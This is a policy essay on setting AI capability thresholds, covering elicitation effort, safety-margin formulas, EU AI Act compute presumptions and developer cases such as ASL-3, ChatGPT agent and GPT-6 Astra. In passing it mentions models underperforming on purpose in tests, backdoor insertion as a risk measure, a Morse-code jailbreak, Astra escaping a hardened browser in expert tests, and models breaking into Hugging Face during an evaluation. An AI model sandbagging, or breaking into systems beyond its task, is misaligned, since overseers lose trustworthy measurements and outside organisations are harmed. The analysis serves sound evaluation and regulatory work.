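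Negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. A threshold rule could do the same by separating whether the company was careless in January from whether its model now counts as above the threshold. The company wasn't careless if the scaffold didn't exist in January, but the model counts as above the threshold from June, because any competent tester would now use the scaffold. The company would owe safeguards from then on but no penalty for the past. The rule would also need a duty to reassess old models, which a simple analogy with careless driving doesn't supply. Regulators could reduce the remaining uncertainty by approving a test plan before the results are known. A company that followed the plan would be safe from punishment, though its model could still cross the threshold later.

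A second difficulty is that part of the state of the art is secret. Developers don't publish all their best training and scaffolding methods, and some ways of getting weapons advice out of a model are too dangerous to publish. A regulator can hardly hold a company to a standard it can't see. Within one jurisdiction this seems manageable. The European Commission's code mentions the secure release of elicitation techniques to the AI Office as one way for a company to show that others can reproduce its results. An office that received such material from several companies could tell which was behind. It could also check whether a company tries equally hard on different tests. If a developer gives its model an elaborate scaffold and many attempts on a coding benchmark, but a bare prompt and one attempt in a hacking test, it has shown that it knew how to run the hacking test better. This helps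 little with a rival government, which has stronger reasons for secrecy than a company does.

For a treaty, the most serious objection is that states may set the standard differently. One government's institute might hold that competent testers always fine-tune, and find that the example model scores 61%. Another might hold, also in good faith, that they fine-tune only when the weights are public, and find that it scores 48%. Within a country, a court can settle such a dispute, and its decision guides later cases, but most treaties have no court that the parties would trust to do this. The governments could agree on minimum conditions for access, computing power and time, like those in Appendix 3.4, and have a joint panel of experts interpret the rest. This would rule out the weakest tests. The panel would have less success deciding whom the testers should match, because that depends on whom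 each government fears. If two governments fear each other, each will want evaluators to match a state laboratory that has the weights, expert staff and months to work, and a reasonable effort will then hardly differ from a worst-case one.

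## The case for requiring worst-case effort

When the possible harm is catastrophic, some would base the rule on possible capability, meaning whatever the best-equipped user could get from the model. Under that rule, the model in the hacking example, which reached 61% after fine-tuning, would be over the threshold.

A requirement for worst-case effort can be mild or strict. A mild rule requires evaluators to try as hard as they can and then counts their best score. A strict rule treats the model as above the threshold until evaluators can rule that out. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model scores 40% after evaluators have tried everything they can. The mild rule places the model below the threshold, but under the strict rule evaluators must also explain why nobody else could get the missing ten points.

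### Why the best-equipped user might set the standard

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw the model if someone finds a dangerous new way to use it. Once the developer or a thief publishes the weights, the developer cannot delete the copies. A test before release therefore has to cover everything users will manage to do with the model for as long as the copies exist.

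Users also get better at drawing out a model's capabilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that scaffolding or further training methods might improve radically and make openly released models much more dangerous over time. If the model is still on the developer's servers, a developer required to reassess it would catch the change in time to act.

Treaties provide another reason to require worst-case effort. The governments that sign them are well-equipped users, with secret methods and a great deal of computing power. A treaty that counted only what a criminal could get through a public website would leave out the use that each government probably fears most, which is use by the other governments.

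Supporters can also argue from the size of the harm. Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent a harm of size H that would otherwise occur with probability p. The safeguards are worth having if p × H is greater than C. If the harm is a thousand times the cost, a chance above one in a thousand is enough. This calculation is crude, since safeguards rarely prevent all of a harm and nobody has a reliable figure for H, but it explains why someone might act long before a test proves anything. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, says that early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but that waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

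### Elicitation as an upper bound

A model's score is normally only a lower bound on its capability, but evaluators need an upper bound to rule a capability out. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has set out what getting one would require. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

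The procedure starts with a measure of risk, which in one of Redwood's examples is the number of backdoors, or hidden ways in, that a model inserts into a company's code. The evaluators then build programming tasks that resemble the company's work. A red team, playing the attacker, gets the model to carry out the most promising attacks it can. Finally, the evaluators extrapolate from these tasks to the real deployment.

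Evaluators can't test every future user, so they bound what users could do with the model by testing it with an adversary at least as dangerous as those users. If this adversary can't get the model over the threshold, weaker users shouldn't be able to either.

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could get from the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do if real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not. A regulator could use a human bound to judge whether a criminal gang could turn a coding agent into a hacking tool, and a generalization bound to judge whether the same agent, harmless in every test, might start breaking into systems when it encounters a real company network. The techniques overlap,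 and a full evaluation often needs both bounds.

### What each bound assumes

A human bound mainly requires comparing labour and skill. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably be more skilled. The criminal group in the European code put in 600 person-days over three months in the earlier example, and the contractors would match that in six days. But they would also have to match the group's skill, and its members are experienced professionals.

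The bound also assumes that the model and its surroundings stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the test when methods improve. Redwood expects the red team to keep ahead of lone attackers, since both can read the same published research, but doubts that any developer could find a substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. Repeating the test also helps only if the developer can still respond to a bad result, which requires the model to remain secure on its servers. This is a problem for the worst-case view because an upper bound would be most useful for published weights, where it is hardest to maintain. Before publishing them, the developer would have to forecast how much methods will improve.

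A generalization bound needs more assumptions. One way to get such a bound is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. The developer must then list the ways the model might still fall short in the test, and argue that the training removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. For instance, the model might keep some aversion to harmful tasks, imitate what a person would do instead of doing its best, or underperform on purpose.

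The other way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This assumes that whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back in training, that the training rewards the best performance, and that the training works with the examples available. Each assumption can fail. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. Human graders may not recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. The model's best strategy may also differ from a human's. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants, so training them to copy people might have made them worse.

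Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Experiments on elicitation methods can help, but they can show only whether a method recovers performance that researchers have already seen, not how much better a model could perform.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers have nonetheless applied something like the strict rule to themselves by treating a threshold as reached even when they could not prove that it was.

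In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for Claude Opus 4. These protections were required once a model could give people with a basic technical background significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them but "could not rule out the need". Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tests that stand in for parts of weapons work, including acquiring a virus. Some outside red-teamers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had previously tested.

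These results were only part of the reason for the stronger protections. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put them on its next most advanced model even if it had not found them necessary, partly to gain practice. Anthropic continued its tests and said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats it as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said that it had no "definitive evidence" of this, and the test results were indeed mixed:

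- On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models, though they all beat the human average of 40%.
- On questions about faulty laboratory protocols it got the best score of any model tested, but remained below the median expert's 42%.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.
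- Seven experts who tried it rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. It still made mistakes that could set back people with some experience by months.

OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High because it considered its earlier models "on the cusp" of that threshold, and reasoned that a series of gains could carry a model across it even if each looked minor. That seems a sensible precaution, because a developer who compares each model only with the last one might never notice the crossing. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside commentary, notes that the agent scored much like o3 on the dangerous-capability tests and that OpenAI was now relying on its safeguards to call the system safe. NTI's *Risky Business* praises the classification as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing the agent without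 comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

The case of GPT-6 Astra went further, from a suspicion to a finding. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, based on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still refers only to "preliminary evidence". The finding followed on 1 September.

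The evidence for that finding was much more direct than in the biology cases. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that its training data included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

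OpenAI still had to judge that these successes added up to the "many hardened real-world critical systems" in its definition. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. The browser attack it found in that evaluation worked with the browser's protective sandbox switched off. These results don't invalidate the successes in OpenAI's tests, but someone who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have placed Astra below Critical.

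Astra's biology results show how much a cautious scoring rule can matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 63.33% (equivalent to 38 correct answers) on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% line. The model had refused many of the questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90% (54 answers). Astra was then above the line on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound", but it allows only for refusals. A better scaffold might also have corrected some of the remaining wrong answers.

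### Whether any strong model could stay below the line

No finite number of failed attempts proves that the next one will fail. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. They mention that people discovered only after one system's release that it gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. A rule that demands certainty may therefore catch every strong model, and governments would learn nothing from the result. There are signs of this in biology, where OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High without definitive evidence.

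Developers have concluded that some models fall below capability thresholds. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4, tested alongside Opus 4, did not come near the ASL-3 threshold, and it determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protections. OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent below High for hacking. The agent could not complete a simulated attack on an online shop unless the testers gave it part of the solution. OpenAI also decided that Astra was not Critical in biology, because it fell short on all four tests related to designing new biological threats. On one test, predicting how well altered virus shells would package, it scored 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600.

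OpenAI describes its evaluations as lower bounds, so decisions based on them would not satisfy a strict rule. In practice, "cannot rule out" seems to mean that the scores are close enough to worry the developer. A company can use that standard internally. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, even though it attached a caveat about "confidently ruling out" that threshold. But a rival government would want to know how much doubt was acceptable and who had decided.

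How serious the objection is depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to add safeguards, a false alarm means some extra computing costs and some refusals of legitimate requests, both of which Anthropic expected from its ASL-3 protections. If development has to stop, a standard that catches every strong model amounts to a ban on strong models, which drafters could write without requiring any tests.

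A separate problem is that a tester who has to exhaust every method would never finish. OpenAI lists more prompting, more fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolds as things that might bring out behaviour its tests missed, and each of these can go on indefinitely. A developer can avoid waiting for a final result by applying the safeguards that crossing the threshold would require, as Anthropic did when it activated its protections while still testing. This limits the burden for a company that can accept the safeguards, but not for a government that badly wants its model to stay below the threshold.

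The testing can also be dangerous. Worst-case testers normally test models without the safeguards that protect the public. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which its models carried out during an evaluation. Requiring worst-case testing would produce hazardous versions of models and instructions for getting more capability out of them, and somebody would have to guard both.

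### Naming an adversary

The main reply to these objections is to specify an adversary's skill, budget and time instead of assuming the best-equipped user imaginable. Existing thresholds do part of this. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold specifies people with a basic technical background, and OpenAI's biology thresholds refer to a novice for High and an expert for Critical. Neither company's definition gives a budget or a time limit. These limits matter because the experts who tried ChatGPT agent thought the real threat was a resourceful novice willing to persist, and a novice who persists for a year is a much stronger adversary than one who persists for a week.

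A clause with the missing figures might read as follows (the numbers are only illustrative):

> A model counts as above the threshold unless a test team has tried to reach the threshold and failed. The team must have at least 20 specialists, the model's weights, six months and €10 million for computing power. It must repeat the test every year while the model is in use.

At 20 working days a month, the team would put in 2,400 person-days, four times the 600 in the criminal group example. The test ends after a known amount of work, and a strong model can stay below the threshold if the team fails.

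The clause would not cover a state laboratory. If a government put 500 specialists to work on the model for a year, they would contribute 120,000 person-days, 50 times as many as the test team. Only another state laboratory could match that effort, and methods would keep improving while it worked. Naming an adversary therefore makes the test possible by excluding more capable adversaries, and the parties would have to agree on which ones to exclude.

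Once its figures are filled in, the clause looks much like a reasonable-effort standard, because it requires a competent team with stated resources and a stated amount of time. The European code's appendix requires the same things less exactly. The clause bases the required effort on the attacker rather than on what good evaluators usually do, but the code already asks its signatories to match likely misusers. The clause also puts the burden of proof on the developer, since a model stays above the threshold if nobody tests it properly. Barnett and Thiergart would do much the same when a developer can't justify its assumptions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how powerful an adversary to name.

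That disagreement seems manageable when the model is on secure servers and the adversary is the size of a criminal gang, because evaluators can put in more effort than the gang and repeat the test when methods change. It is much harder to settle when the weights are published, because the adversary then includes everyone who will ever download the model, using methods that nobody has invented yet. An annual test might show that the model had crossed the threshold, but by then nobody could recall the copies. Governments that take this risk seriously would have to decide before release, and allow for more capability than any team had yet found.

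## The case for a safety margin

People who favour a safety margin accept that tests will miss some of a model's ability, so they set the trigger, the score at which the rule takes effect, below the dangerous level. In the hacking example, a trigger of 37% instead of 50% would have caught the model when it was tested with tools, before fine-tuning added another 13 points. But the drafters would have had to guess the size of that gain beforehand, presumably from experience with earlier models.

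A safety margin is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It keeps the predictability of a fixed test, and evaluators don't have to make a dangerous fine-tuned version of every model or prove that they tried hard enough.

### What the margin has to cover

Evaluators may miss abilities that a better-equipped user could already draw out at the time of the test. Better methods may later get more from the same weights. The developer may also keep training the model, or build a stronger one, before the next test. Drafters should estimate these three risks separately because they have different remedies. Harder testing reduces what evaluators miss today, and more frequent testing limits how much capabilities can grow between tests. Neither helps much against methods invented after the developer publishes the weights.

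The arithmetic is easiest with time horizons, which can be multiplied. (On a percentage scale, multiplying any score above about 14% by seven gives more than 100%.) Call the dangerous time horizon D. The elicitation factor, e, is how many times longer the horizon would be for the best-equipped user than it was in the test. If e is 7, a model that manages ten-minute tasks in the test could manage 70-minute tasks for that user. The growth factor, g, is how many times longer horizons will become before the next test:

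g = 2^(interval / doubling time)

A model's test score times e times g is therefore what a user might get from it, or from its successor, by the time of the next test. To keep that below D, the rule has to take effect at

trigger = D / (e × g)

Suppose the dangerous level is 16 hours, evaluators test every six months, and horizons double every four months. Horizons then grow between tests by a factor g of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If e is 7, roughly a factor researchers have measured in one set of tests, the product of g and e is about 20. The trigger is 16 hours divided by 20, or 48 minutes.

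Drafters can include later methods in e, since the formula has no separate term for them. Multiplying a factor of 3.5 for what testers miss today by 2 for what others discover later would also give 7. The drafters would have to avoid counting the same improvement twice, since a doubling time measured on successive models may already reflect better scaffolds. They should also set g to 1 for a model that nobody will train further, which raises the trigger to about 2 hours 17 minutes.

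### Why the trigger may catch almost everything

A 48-minute trigger is 4.3 doublings below 16 hours. At four months per doubling, the leading models would cross it about 17 months before they reached 16 hours in the same test. Leading models can already do software tasks that take a skilled person several hours, so the trigger would apply to nearly all of these models, as well as many cheaper ones that are a year or more behind.

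The result depends heavily on e. If e is 2, the trigger rises to about 2 hours 50 minutes, and the leading models would cross it ten months early instead of 17. That would spare many older and smaller models, though probably not the newest leading ones. Testing every three months instead of six would also raise the trigger:

| Elicitation factor | Trigger, tests every six months | Trigger, tests every three months |
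|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48 min | 1 h 22 min |
| 2 | 2 h 50 min | 4 h 45 min |
| 1.5 | 3 h 46 min | 6 h 21 min |

False alarms can do harm. Gekker and colleagues warn that an over-strict test may restrict useful models needlessly and lead people to distrust it when a real danger appears. A government that had seen the test flag 30 harmless models would probably not take the next alarm very seriously.

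### The margins developers have used

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's policy set a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is roughly the training compute that a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. Its tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still that far below the level of concern. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, so that a model that narrowly passed one test could not reach the dangerous level before the next.

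If growth between tests used up the factor of four, only a factor of 1.5 was left for everything else. That is small compared with the five- to twentyfold gains from elicitation that the AI Security Institute cites. But Anthropic's definition of a dangerous model also covered capabilities that further work costing less than 1% of the training budget could bring out. The company promised to test with close to its best methods, and to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

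The policy also covered mistakes in both directions. If a model set off the warning and Anthropic did not have the next level of security ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one before continuing. If it turned out that testers had under-elicited a model already in use, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the margin, Anthropic expected that it usually would not need to withdraw the model.

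In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the factor of six with a judgment. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Evaluators then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising improvements in the methods available to a moderately resourced group. They allowed for the possibility that customers would fine-tune the model or that someone would steal it in the following months. If they could not show this, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

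Anthropic gives its reasons in the current policy's changelog. Specific methods went out of date, and the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine with confidence how large the margin should be. Testing every three months had also pushed teams toward frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. This complicates the formula, because a shorter interval reduces g but may increase e if the tests get worse. A LessWrong commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the old promise about under-elicited models and considers the new text slightly worse.

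The 2026 policy has no numerical margin. It provides for Risk Reports every three to six months, with a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A company can use its own judgment instead, but a treaty would need a number or somebody whose judgment all the parties accept.

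Google DeepMind started from a similar design in May 2024. It aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with an "adequate safety buffer" below each critical level. It did not say how large the buffer was, but a buffer smaller than a factor of six in effective compute could not have covered the growth between tests. A later version replaces these intervals with regular testing and adds an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model may be approaching a critical level.

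Google DeepMind (2025) says that these early-warning tests are still at the core of its risk assessments and that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels call for proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. The company now has intermediate levels with milder consequences instead of one lowered trigger.

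### Two margins in the European code

The phrase "sufficiently wide safety margin" appears in Appendix 2.2 of the European Commission's code, where it has a narrow purpose. The appendix lets a company treat a new model as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible error, though the company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The new model must also introduce no new risk scenario and have no other known difference that would materially increase the risk.

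The margin covers measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. Suppose the reference model scored 45% on a hacking benchmark and the new one scores 44%. If each figure could be off by three points, a cautious company might want the new model to score 39% or less before calling it similarly safe. A model that qualifies is exempt from several requirements, including outside evaluation. The appendix therefore helps determine how much testing a model needs, but it doesn't specify how far below a dangerous level a rule should take effect.

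A more general requirement in Measure 4.1 comes much closer to the view discussed here. Companies must include a safety margin whenever they decide whether a serious risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, capability improvements after the assessment, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. It must also allow for safeguards that fail or that users get around, which the formula above leaves out.

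The code gives no figures for either margin, but companies have to describe the general margin in their report to the AI Office, along with the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The AI Office could use those estimates to check whether a company's allowance for growth is realistic, but it has nothing comparable for checking the elicitation factor.

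### Who estimates the elicitation factor

A developer knows its own model best but has a reason to choose a small e, since that raises the trigger. Governments would also be biased. A state with the leading models would argue for a small e, while a state that wanted to slow the leader down would argue for a large one. But unlike a dispute about one test result, this argument could take place before anyone knows which model will cross the threshold first.

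An independent panel could set e for new models using the record of older ones. For each older model, it would divide the best result anyone has since obtained by the result of the standard test at release. Suppose ten older models had ratios of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 4, but a rule with e = 4 would have underestimated three of the ten. Setting e at 8 would have covered all ten but overstated what most of them could do. Governments, rather than the panel, have to decide how many underestimates they can tolerate.

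A ratio taken from old models could be too small for the next generation, because large budgets tend to benefit newer models more. The best result so far is also only a lower bound on what the old models could do.

A single safety factor is unlikely to fit every domain. Extra attempts should help a hacker, who can check them with a program, much more than a novice in biology. Refusals can create a large gap that has little to do with scaffolds or computing power, as they did in GPT-6 Astra's biology results. Time horizons suit software tasks much better than laboratory work, so a biology rule would probably need its margin in points. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 policy that higher danger levels might need more frequent tests or a larger margin. A table of factors by domain and type of release seems more defensible than a single number, although governments would have more details to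 dispute.

### Smaller margins for better tests

If the multiplier e is right for the test that evaluators actually ran, the estimate of possible capability doesn't depend on how hard they tried. A thorough team gets a higher score but needs a smaller e, because less remains for others to find, so score times e comes to the same result. A rule that applies one e to every tester penalises careful work, because a thorough team's higher score then produces a higher estimate.

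Suppose a model could reach three hours for its best-equipped user. A team that runs only a basic test, for which e really is 7, measures 26 minutes, so the model stays below the 48-minute trigger. A better team measures two hours on the same model, which puts it far above the trigger even though it is no more dangerous. Using the same trigger for both teams would therefore give developers an incentive to test badly.

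The correction is to use a smaller margin when testing is better. After the two-hour result, the remaining factor is only 1.5, so the trigger should be 3 hours 46 minutes. The model then stays below the trigger under both tests. This is the right result, because even at three hours the model would not reach 16 hours before the next test. A deliberately cautious default factor also gives developers a reason to test well. If the basic test had given one hour, the model would be over the 48-minute trigger, but a thorough test could still clear the model.

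Someone has to verify that the better test has closed the gap, because a developer could claim the smaller margin after an effort that looked impressive but didn't work. One way would be to give an outside team the model and a fixed period to beat the developer's score. If the developer reported two hours and the outsiders got three, e would have to be at least 1.5. The rule should set a minimum for e above 1 even if the outsiders didn't beat the score, because they can miss things too. The European code already contains part of this idea. It attaches extra uncertainty to a lack of outside evaluators, which in effect makes a company's margin larger.

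A low trigger is also easier to accept if crossing it leads only to a more thorough test. Anthropic's 2024 policy had such a checkpoint for automated AI research. Once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, the company would test it for the full threshold and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly so. A treaty could similarly use a low-effort test with a 48-minute trigger to decide which models need a thorough one, and apply the full consequences only to models that cross the higher trigger that the thorough test justifies. This would save much work on weaker models. Nearly all the leading models would go on to the thorough test, so the parties would still have to agree on what it must include and who may run it.

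## The case for presuming capability from training compute

Either a low-effort test or the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, can be used to decide which models need a closer look. Under the compute approach, a model trained with more than a stated amount is presumed to be over the capability threshold until its developer proves otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). Testing comes after this presumption, and a developer who doesn't test gains nothing, because the model still counts as over the threshold.

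Training compute is an attractive basis for presuming capability because it barely depends on how hard evaluators try. In the hacking example, the model's score rose from 35% to 48% and then 61% as evaluators tried harder, but its training compute hardly changed, since fine-tuning adds comparatively little. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and a regulator can compare the figure with the number of chips and the time they ran. Computing power is also easier to monitor and restrict than hacking skill because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* quotes a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

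### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. In one, which suits many language models, the developer multiplies six by the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and by the number of training tokens. By this estimate, training a model with 250 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

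The other method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would take about 70 days to reach the same total. An inspector who knows the data centre can therefore check a figure that the developer calculated from the model.

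The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are within 30% of the truth. For this model, the real figure could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^25, all of which is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. But a reported 9 × 10^24 could really be about 1.2 × 10^25, so a model with that estimate could be on either side of the threshold.

Which compute to count is more open to dispute. Developers generally have to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out compute used to test the model or to run failed experiments that only taught its researchers something.

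### What Article 51 presumes

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute is only evidence of capability here, so a developer can argue against the presumption.

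The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The threshold is still 10^25 in the July 2026 text, which includes the changes made by the Digital Omnibus, a law that revised parts of the Act.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the text, first lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. Later criteria include evaluations of the model's capabilities and its number of users. Designation matters most for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because the presumption doesn't cover them.

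### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the compute threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, the guidelines say they should estimate training compute before the main training run starts. A developer planning a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would normally have to notify the Commission before the model exists.

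With the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Under the guidelines, the developer has to supply the evidence, and the European Commission assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The developer should include actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission strongly advises including other details relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it is likely to use.

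Safeguards don't help the developer's case. If a model could help hackers but its safeguards prevent this, the Commission still considers the model to present a systemic risk, which the safeguards help the developer manage. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides, so it can't delay them by filing a hopeless argument.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be seriously incomplete or misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. If a model was instead designated under Annex XIII, its developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must offer new reasons.

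The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It is hard to tell from outside whether any developer has tried to rebut the presumption because, according to the guidelines, developers submit their rebuttal documents through a platform that keeps them confidential. However, Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If a model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP were missing from an up-to-date list, that might indicate a successful rebuttal.

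A treaty could copy most of this procedure, but probably not the standard a developer has to meet. Under the Act, a developer can succeed by showing that its model lags behind the most advanced ones. As those improve, a model notified in 2028 might avoid the classification with the same hacking ability that would have kept a 2026 model in it.

### A weak rebuttal and a strong one

The presumption removes the incentive to avoid testing, but a developer who can escape the rule with a low score still has a reason to test weakly, because that is the easiest way to get one. The rule therefore has to set a minimum effort for rebuttal tests, such as the European code's state-of-the-art standard. Article 52 requires only "sufficiently substantiated" arguments. The guidelines don't specify prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning for the benchmark results, and a forecast made before training involves no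 elicitation.

Suppose a treaty presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can solve at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, mostly on translated texts, and argues that the model is bad at hacking. In the company's first test, the model gets a bare prompt and one attempt at each task. It solves 22, refuses 33 and fails the other 45.

A review panel should reject this result. If the model could have solved every task it refused, its score would have been 55, which is over the threshold. It might also have solved some of the 45 failed tasks if the testers had given it tools. Under a presumption of capability, the panel can reject the result even though the test doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

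The company tries again with a version that doesn't refuse. It supplies tools and a good scaffold, fine-tunes the model on similar tasks and allows five attempts at each one. The model solves 31. An outside team then gets the weights and 20 business days to improve the result, and reaches 33. That small gain suggests that no large improvements are easy to find. In the original hacking example, fine-tuning added 13 points to the score with tools. Another gain of that size would take the translation model to only 46.

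The panel could reasonably accept this second submission. It should require the company to return to the panel if the company trains the model further, or if anyone gets a much higher score with the model. The first condition resembles the AI Act's duty to notify again when the facts change. The second covers better scaffolds that appear later.

A dishonest company might run the strong test in private, score 61, and submit only the weak result. The rule should therefore require developers to disclose every relevant test, including unfinished ones. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission reverse a decision that was based on incomplete information, but someone first has to discover what is missing.

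Reviewers are in a better position if they can run the model themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the European Commission may demand when it evaluates a model, which can include the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. These rules cover evaluations in general and don't create a special procedure for rebuttals. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover, since 2 August 2026, although it describes technical discussions with developers as its first choice.

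### Who should have to prove what

Researchers disagree about whether developers should bear the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Luca Righetti's view with that of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. Righetti recommends tests that would clearly persuade policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify measures such as a pause. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make biological weapons with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries commonly must.

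Righetti's approach makes a false alarm much less likely, but such a trial takes time, and the model stays unrestricted until it ends. Miotti and Wasil's approach avoids this delay but may restrict harmless models. They also concede that developers can't yet provide the ideal evidence, which would include an understanding of how a system reaches its conclusions.

Under a compute presumption, developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute have to prove that those models are below the capability threshold. Other developers can carry on until a regulator has a reason to object. That seems a fair compromise if most dangerous models are above the compute cutoff and most harmless ones are below it.

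### Models on the wrong side of the line

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP may soon catch too many models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. The chairs who led drafting of the European code have since warned that the threshold may soon cover hundreds of models. Rebuttals would then no longer be exceptional. If 200 developers each submitted a serious rebuttal, the Commission would have to check 200 elaborate tests, and it would be tempted to approve the harmless-looking models quickly.

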